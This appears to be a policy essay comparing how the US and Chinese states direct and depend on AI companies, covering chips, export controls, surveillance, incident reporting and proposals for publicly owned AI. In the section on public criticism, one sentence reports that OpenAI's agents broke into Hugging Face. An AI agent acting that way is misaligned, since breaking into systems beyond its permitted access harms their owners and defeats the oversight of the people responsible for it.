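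Cottier and Bye estimate that the working chips at Horinger have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger is probably one of China's largest sites, though Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it.

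China is less constrained by buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, including data centres that do no AI work (*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026). Yew and Wen expect China's building of power stations to help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). State direction has probably helped most with electricity, because state-owned companies build most of the grid and can plan it decades ahead.

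China is mainly short of good chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has about two and a half times the performance of the H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power will be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei cannot meet demand even at home and has put off selling its AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

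American export controls cause much of this shortage by denying China the most advanced chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 100 times as much computing power.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The estimate appears in an argument for keeping export controls, but it also implies that with free access to chips, China would be much closer to the United States in AI, even if its political system stayed the same.

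Chinese companies get around part of the shortage by renting computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026. That is twelve times the estimate for Horinger, so comparing single sites understates what Chinese developers can use. But Washington could restrict these rentals. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Zhipu's next model until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

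Beijing has made the shortage worse. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for years. Yet the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, and the model was late. The policy may still work if it gives Huawei the customers it needs to improve. In that case, the Chinese government is accepting weaker AI now to get a chip supply that no foreign power can cut off.

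Chip controls cannot explain the whole American lead, because the first broad controls took effect in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had hardly had time to matter. State direction does not fully explain China's progress since then either. DeepSeek, for example, funded its early work with money from its parent hedge fund. The evidence suggests that state direction gave China plenty of electricity and a domestic chip industry, private companies produced the models, and American controls limited what both could achieve.

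### Does obedience make the army better informed?

On paper, the Chinese state has more control over the AI it uses than the American state does. No Chinese company has publicly refused to let the PLA use its model for a particular purpose, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and the National Intelligence Law would make refusal risky. China's domestic chips, though poor, also protect it from pressure from foreign suppliers.

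A supplier that is afraid to refuse may also be afraid to report that its product doesn't work. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets by itself. A Chinese company with the same doubts might keep them to itself, especially if a senior officer had already promised results. This would leave little public trace, so it is hard to know how often it happens.

Corruption in China's ordinary weapons buying gives some reason to worry about its military AI. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department for five years before becoming defence minister, and the Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for bribery. Bloomberg reported that year that American intelligence had learned of missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Discovering that a targeting model fails in fog takes much more skill, and more freedom to report bad news, than opening a missile and finding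 water.

State investment can also reward people who are good at pleasing officials. Local officials backed Hongxin, a Wuhan chipmaker that planned to spend 128 billion yuan, although its founders had little experience making chips. It ran out of money in 2020 without starting production. American investors also waste money on AI, but most of it is their own rather than the public's.

Reports that Chinese data centres are empty deserve more caution. Everlyn and colleagues call this idea a lazy assumption, and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Huawei's shortage of chips also suggests that useful computing power does not stay idle for long. There may have been real waste in 2023 and 2024, when local governments built sites far from customers, but that does not mean it continues on the same scale.

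### Reporting, labels and public criticism

China has stricter national rules than the United States for some AI harms. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The Chinese rules cover all kinds of cyber incidents, so they would apply to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital but not necessarily to a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident.

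Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One label must be visible to users, and another must be in the file's metadata, where social networks have to check for it. A provider can supply content without the visible label if a user asks, but it must keep a record for at least six months. People can again avoid the rule by using open-weight models. The United States has no such federal rule, even for political advertisements.

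Reporting software flaws quickly helps society only if the people at risk learn what they need to know. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own software to the industry ministry within two days of finding them. The ministry shares its reports with other state bodies. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that these bodies include organisations working for the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. An agency that learns about a flaw before most users have the patch can use it to attack them.

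In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too. The engineer had done what most security experts would recommend, and other companies will have noticed the punishment.

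The largest difference in resilience comes from public criticism. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside evaluators investigated, newspapers covered the story and California sued. A Chinese company might fix a similar fault faster under orders, but journalists and opposition politicians could not press the government to explain why its inspectors had missed it. China's early handling of Covid-19 shows the danger of suppressing warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "spreading rumours" after he had warned colleagues about a new disease, and officials lost time they could have used to contain it.

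### The price in privacy and political freedom

The Chinese state uses AI to watch its citizens on a scale that no democracy has attempted. In Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, police combined data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's police app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using "too much" electricity or avoiding the front door. The system flagged some people whom officials then sent to detention camps.

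Private companies supplied much of the surveillance technology. McFaul and colleagues report that iFlytek helped develop an automatic system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2020 the surveillance research company IPVM published an internal Huawei document about a test of software that could recognise Uyghur faces and set off an alarm. Huawei said the software had not gone into use.

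Language models have also made censorship easier. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples meant to train a model to find sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A language model can recognise such complaints even when people use puns or nicknames to avoid the banned words that older filters looked for.

China protects people's privacy from companies. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is in some ways stricter than anything Congress has passed, and new rules in 2025 limited private use of facial recognition. But the 2021 law lets state bodies use people's data without telling them if doing so would interfere with the bodies' duties. American agencies also exploit gaps in privacy law, but judges can close some of those gaps, and voters can replace the legislators who leave them open.

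Mass surveillance can make the country less secure too. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell a database, apparently from the Shanghai police, and claimed it held records on a billion people. Reporters confirmed that some of the records were real. Chinese social networks then blocked searches about the leak, which made it harder for many people in the database to learn that criminals might have their details.

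### Where the two systems have moved closer

Since 2025 the US government has adopted several methods that Americans used to associate with China. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In 2026 it switched off two of Anthropic's models and began to influence who could use new ones first, in what critics call de facto licensing.

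China has been more open than the United States in one respect. It publishes its rules on generative AI and the standard that sets the pass marks, so companies can look up what regulators expect. The White House keeps its framework for reviewing new models secret, although that framework is narrower, covering hacking but not political opinions.

China has moved towards markets in some ways. A 2025 law promised private companies fairer treatment. In January 2026, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, so they now have to satisfy investors as well as officials.

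The two countries still differ most in how they treat people who disagree with the government. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company sued, criticised the defence secretary in public, and later sold shares to the public. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time. Ma then largely disappeared from public view for months. His treatment gives an engineer who thinks a Chinese military AI programme is failing good reason to hesitate before saying so.

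## Would publicly owned AI reduce the dependence?

The American and Chinese governments both rely on companies to build their best AI models. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House staffer Alex Pascal urged the US government to build some of its own. They use "public AI" to mean both computing, data and models that the government owns and runs, and regulation of private AI companies as utilities, like railways and telephone networks. With public AI, the government would depend less on its suppliers. But its current programmes are far too small to produce a frontier model, and a bigger programme would still have to buy its chips from private companies.

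### What the government would own

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build more data centres, train and run models in them, organise public data for AI, and hire many more specialists. They consider the specialists critical. They blame agencies' decades of contracting out technical work for high consultants' fees, uneven quality and failures such as the launch of the government's health insurance website. Government engineers could build systems themselves and tell when a company's product was poor or overpriced.

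The main security argument for publicly owned AI is independence. A government with its own AI could keep working if a supplier withdrew or failed. It could also bargain harder, because a company has a reason to charge less and deliver on time if it knows the government can do the work itself. The public system could provide this leverage while handling little of the work, but it would have to be good enough for the company to believe the government might switch to it.

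Sitaraman and Pascal also want public employees in classified facilities to be the first to handle any model that might be catastrophically dangerous. They expect companies to release such a model before testing it properly, and they trust the government's long experience with nuclear weapons and disease samples. That experience does not automatically carry over to AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, left the internet connection on while testing Mythos 5.

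### Three rules for private companies

The government would still buy much of its AI, so Sitaraman and Pascal also want to regulate the sellers. They stress three rules from older regulated industries.

**Structural separation** stops a company that owns essential infrastructure from also selling services that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, since a railway with its own mine could overcharge rival mines. In AI, the rule could separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers. Google is all three, and it rents computers to Anthropic, a competitor. If Google used that position to drive Anthropic out of business, the government would have one fewer supplier. But separation would put at risk Google's ability to design its chips and models to suit each other, and the funding Gemini gets from Google's other businesses.

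An **equal treatment** rule would require chipmakers, cloud providers and developers to serve all customers on the same terms, so that none could cut off or overcharge an agency or a start-up. It would have done little for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applied to every customer. It might also have prohibited Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first. A workable rule would need an exception for dangerous models, and someone would have to decide which models qualified.

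**Limits on foreign ownership** could require that a company's directors be American and that Americans own most of its shares, to stop a foreign government from gaining influence over a company that the armed forces rely on. Gulf state investment funds have already put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. However, the rule would leave the companies with less capital, and it could not apply to TSMC or ASML, the foreign companies on which every American AI developer depends.

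### The objections, and how good the answers are

Supporters of national champions say that such rules would slow American companies and help China. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that companies with little competition innovate less, and that a company's profits can conflict with its country's interests. Their point about interests is convincing, because chip companies have lobbied to sell to China. Their point about competition fits chips much better than models, because the leading model developers compete fiercely.

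Defenders of big companies often cite AT&T, the telephone monopoly whose Bell Labs invented the transistor. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that AT&T was heavily regulated, with controlled prices and public duties. That is true, but AT&T's protection from competition also helped pay for the research, so the example gives only limited support to rules meant to increase competition.

Other critics say the government would be too slow, spend too much and duplicate what companies already do. Sitaraman and Pascal respond that public AI would work alongside private AI, and cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. These successes show what the government can achieve when it spends heavily, but they are weaker evidence for public ownership, since Warp Speed mostly paid private companies to develop and make the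 vaccines.

Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that papers like Sitaraman and Pascal's often rely on ideas six months out of date, "an eternity in the AI industry". Their proposal is now dated in one respect, but the change favours it. Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the debate over open and closed models. Open-weight models now trail the frontier by only a few months, so the government could adapt one instead of training its own from scratch.

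Staffing is harder. Sitaraman and Pascal call the need to hire many technical people "a feature, not a bug", because the government lacks them anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* describes a fictional applicant, Maya, who has a top degree and two years' experience of building models, and wants to serve her country. The bureaucracy might still drive her away. Pay is another obstacle, since the general federal scale stops just short of $200,000 while AI companies pay some researchers millions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers. It also orders a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts who can help when needed, though many of them will presumably work for the companies whose products they would judge.

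### What the money would buy

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3–5 billion, which works out to about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the cluster. The table shows how many chips each sum would buy at that price. The public programmes also pay for research and staff, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

| Project | Amount | Chips at $40,000 each |
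|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "sovereign AI arsenal" (requested, over several years) | $46 billion | 1,150,000 |
| A cluster the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about $22 billion | 550,000 |
| Genesis Mission, commitments from all agencies | over $5 billion | 125,000 |
| FASST (requested for 2025) | $455 million | about 11,400 |
| National AI Research Resource, per year | about $30 million | 750 |

FASST was a Biden administration plan to use the Energy Department's data, staff and supercomputers for AI in science and national security. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The funding requested for FASST would not have paid for that run, and the largest runs become more expensive every year.

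The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, has similar aims and more money, but its budget is unclear. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion by July. The Energy Department's call for projects offered just over $293 million, according to FedScoop, so most of the $5 billion must come from elsewhere.

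Genesis also spreads its money widely. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. In October the department announced another $159 million for twelve larger, second-phase projects (Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), an average of about $13 million each. Grants of that size can support useful science but cannot fund a competitor to OpenAI.

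Some of the money may come at the expense of other research. The 2027 budget request would cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, or about $1.1 billion. Yet combined funding for all the programmes under the same under secretary, Darío Gil, would rise by $116 million (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*), so his other offices would gain about $1.2 billion. Gil, who also directs Genesis, denies reports that he is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The request explains why scientists are worried, though it does not prove those reports right.

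Gil has spent months asking Congress for more money, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The American Geophysical Union reports that congressional appropriators support Genesis but have asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs (AGU, 2026).

Only the Pentagon's AI arsenal would be large enough to match a leading company's data centre. Congress has not yet funded it, and even if it does, the chips will need replacing every few years. CNAS (2026) argued in August that defence and intelligence agencies will want far more AI than the government could supply, even on an optimistic forecast, and that they should use commercial data centres instead of building their own. If that is right, public AI cannot replace commercial AI, but it could provide a reserve for the most important work.

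### How public are the public programmes?

The National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing power, but much of that power comes from companies. When its pilot began in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and support, about as much as the programme now receives from the government in a year. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that such a programme is not truly public. They say the same of the Joint Common Foundation, a platform for building military AI that the Pentagon launched in 2021. A contractor developed and operated it using a private cloud.

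Genesis has the same weakness. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations to support it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The department had already announced that its largest planned AI machine, Solstice, would use 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Oracle would help build it. These arrangements give government scientists better tools, but they also make Genesis dependent on many of the Pentagon's suppliers.

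### Three degrees of public ownership

How much public AI would reduce the government's reliance on private companies depends on how much the government owns. It could take over the leading developers, build a smaller model for sensitive work, or keep buying models while controlling the data, testing and surrounding software.

| | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
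| Full nationalisation | Companies' refusals, usage policies and pricing power | Private chip suppliers, outages and theft | One owner builds, uses and regulates AI |
| Smaller public model | Refusals and unannounced changes in the work it handles | Chips, and companies' models for everything else | An outdated model that few outsiders can examine |
| Public data, testing and integration | Much of the lock-in to platforms, and changes that nobody notices | Companies can still refuse, fail or raise prices | Poor government software, and easier surveillance |

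### Taking over the companies

The public AI that Sitaraman and Pascal propose would exist alongside private companies, so it is not nationalisation. It is attractive because the government could order its own laboratory to keep a model running and to drop any limit on how the model is used.

Nationalizing AI companies would be enormously expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay owners "just compensation" for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, slightly more than the Pentagon's budget request for 2027. The president would probably need Congress's approval too. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without that approval. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a more limited proposal by Joel Dodge, under which the president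 would use the Defense Production Act to create a public cloud.

The government might also lose much of what it had paid for. Many of the researchers are foreigners who could not easily get security clearances, and others might resign. Foreign customers, such as a French bank, help pay for the next model, but they might hesitate to send their data to a company that the US government owned. If officials merged the laboratories to save money, the government would also lose the protection of having several suppliers.

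Nationalising the AI industry would recreate the conflict of interest at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Officials who had spent trillions of dollars on AI would find it hard to admit that a model was unsafe.

### A smaller model for sensitive work

The June memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, but it already lets them develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, want Congress to set up a commission to study whether models made only for the military would reduce the risks of mixing commercial and military uses. That proposal is suitably cautious, because nobody has yet shown that such models would reduce those risks.

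An agency could take an open-weight model, train it further on its own records and run it on a classified network. No company could then withdraw or change the model. Switzerland's public universities went further in 2025 and trained their own model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. Apertus is well behind the best commercial models, and the supercomputer uses Nvidia chips.

An adapted open-weight model would be good enough to translate documents or sort intelligence reports, but it would be a poor choice for finding software flaws. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and an intelligence agency would worry about hidden behaviour in them. If the agency insisted on an American model, it would depend on an American company's willingness to keep publishing its models.

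A model trained on top-secret reports might reveal their contents to users with lower clearances, so the agency would need separate versions for different groups of users. Each would need testing and updating.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that users will not wait for a public model to catch up with commercial ones. Military laboratories had built AI tools before GenAI.mil opened, but the number of users has grown about twentyfold since the start of 2025, after the portal brought in commercial models. Some of that growth came from better promotion and more computing power. Still, a public model that people avoid will be little use as a backup.

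### Owning the data and the tests

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts of its AI infrastructure. They give priority to the data systems that models learn from and use to produce battlefield intelligence. The military would keep buying commercial models. They accept that their plan would be inefficient at first and would require money up front.

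Publicly owned AI would address the lock-in that is hardest to escape. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, although Toh and Mullins consider it unclear whether it has found an adequate replacement. Replacing Palantir's platform would probably be harder still, because engineers would have to reconnect every data source. Toh and Ayoub compare this kind of dependence with the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon left maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, early in that programme and has struggled to oversee repairs and control costs ever since. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems.

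The government has also let suppliers help design the tests. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its language-model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing such models. Some industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare that idea with the self-regulation that aviation officials allowed Boeing before the fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Government checks can find serious problems in contractors' systems. A September 2025 Army memo described a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors as having "critical deficiencies" because the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

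Employing a thousand engineers would cost little compared with building a frontier model. If each cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $300 million a year, about 13% of what the Pentagon requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network in 2027. They could not rebuild Maven quickly, but they could take over some of its data connections and test every new model.

There is a good case against the government writing this software itself. DefenseScoop's *What happens inside the Pentagon is special* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that "bespoke builds create bespoke problems", such as patchwork systems that need their own staff and years of expensive support. Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes*, by a developer with 14 years' experience of military command software, argues that poor integration is a greater risk than a lack of money, and that the government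 and companies should share responsibility for integration. The Pentagon could follow both articles' advice by owning the data, the definitions that connect it and the tests, while paying companies to write much of the code.

The June memorandum moves a little in this direction. It orders shared exchanges for data and models, standard testing methods, and a plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range. The centres and the test range depend on funding from Congress.

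This option would reduce dependence more per dollar than the other two. It would not help if a supplier refused service, so the government would still need several suppliers and an open-weight model in reserve. It could also make surveillance easier, because a public system that combined every agency's records would give officials a more complete picture of each citizen than they have today.

### Who would watch the government?

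Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to receive more scrutiny from Congress, the courts and the press than private AI does. That is plausible for a civilian science programme but doubtful for classified work. Toh and Ayoub point out that courts almost never examine what the government does in classified work, and that Congress often lacks the information and expertise to challenge it. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

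Toh and Ayoub describe commercial military AI as a "triple black box" because a supplier's trade secrets add to official secrecy and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. Public ownership would remove the supplier's secrets, but it would also leave no company to refuse a use, go to court or start a public argument, as Anthropic did.

Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the government's record of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight to accompany public AI. Those protections could come too late, because an agency can start using a model the day it is ready, while Congress may take years to pass a privacy law. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon's testing office to have more staff, remain independent and publish an unclassified report every year. These changes would be quicker to make because the office already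 exists. The second Trump administration has instead cut the office's staff and spending.
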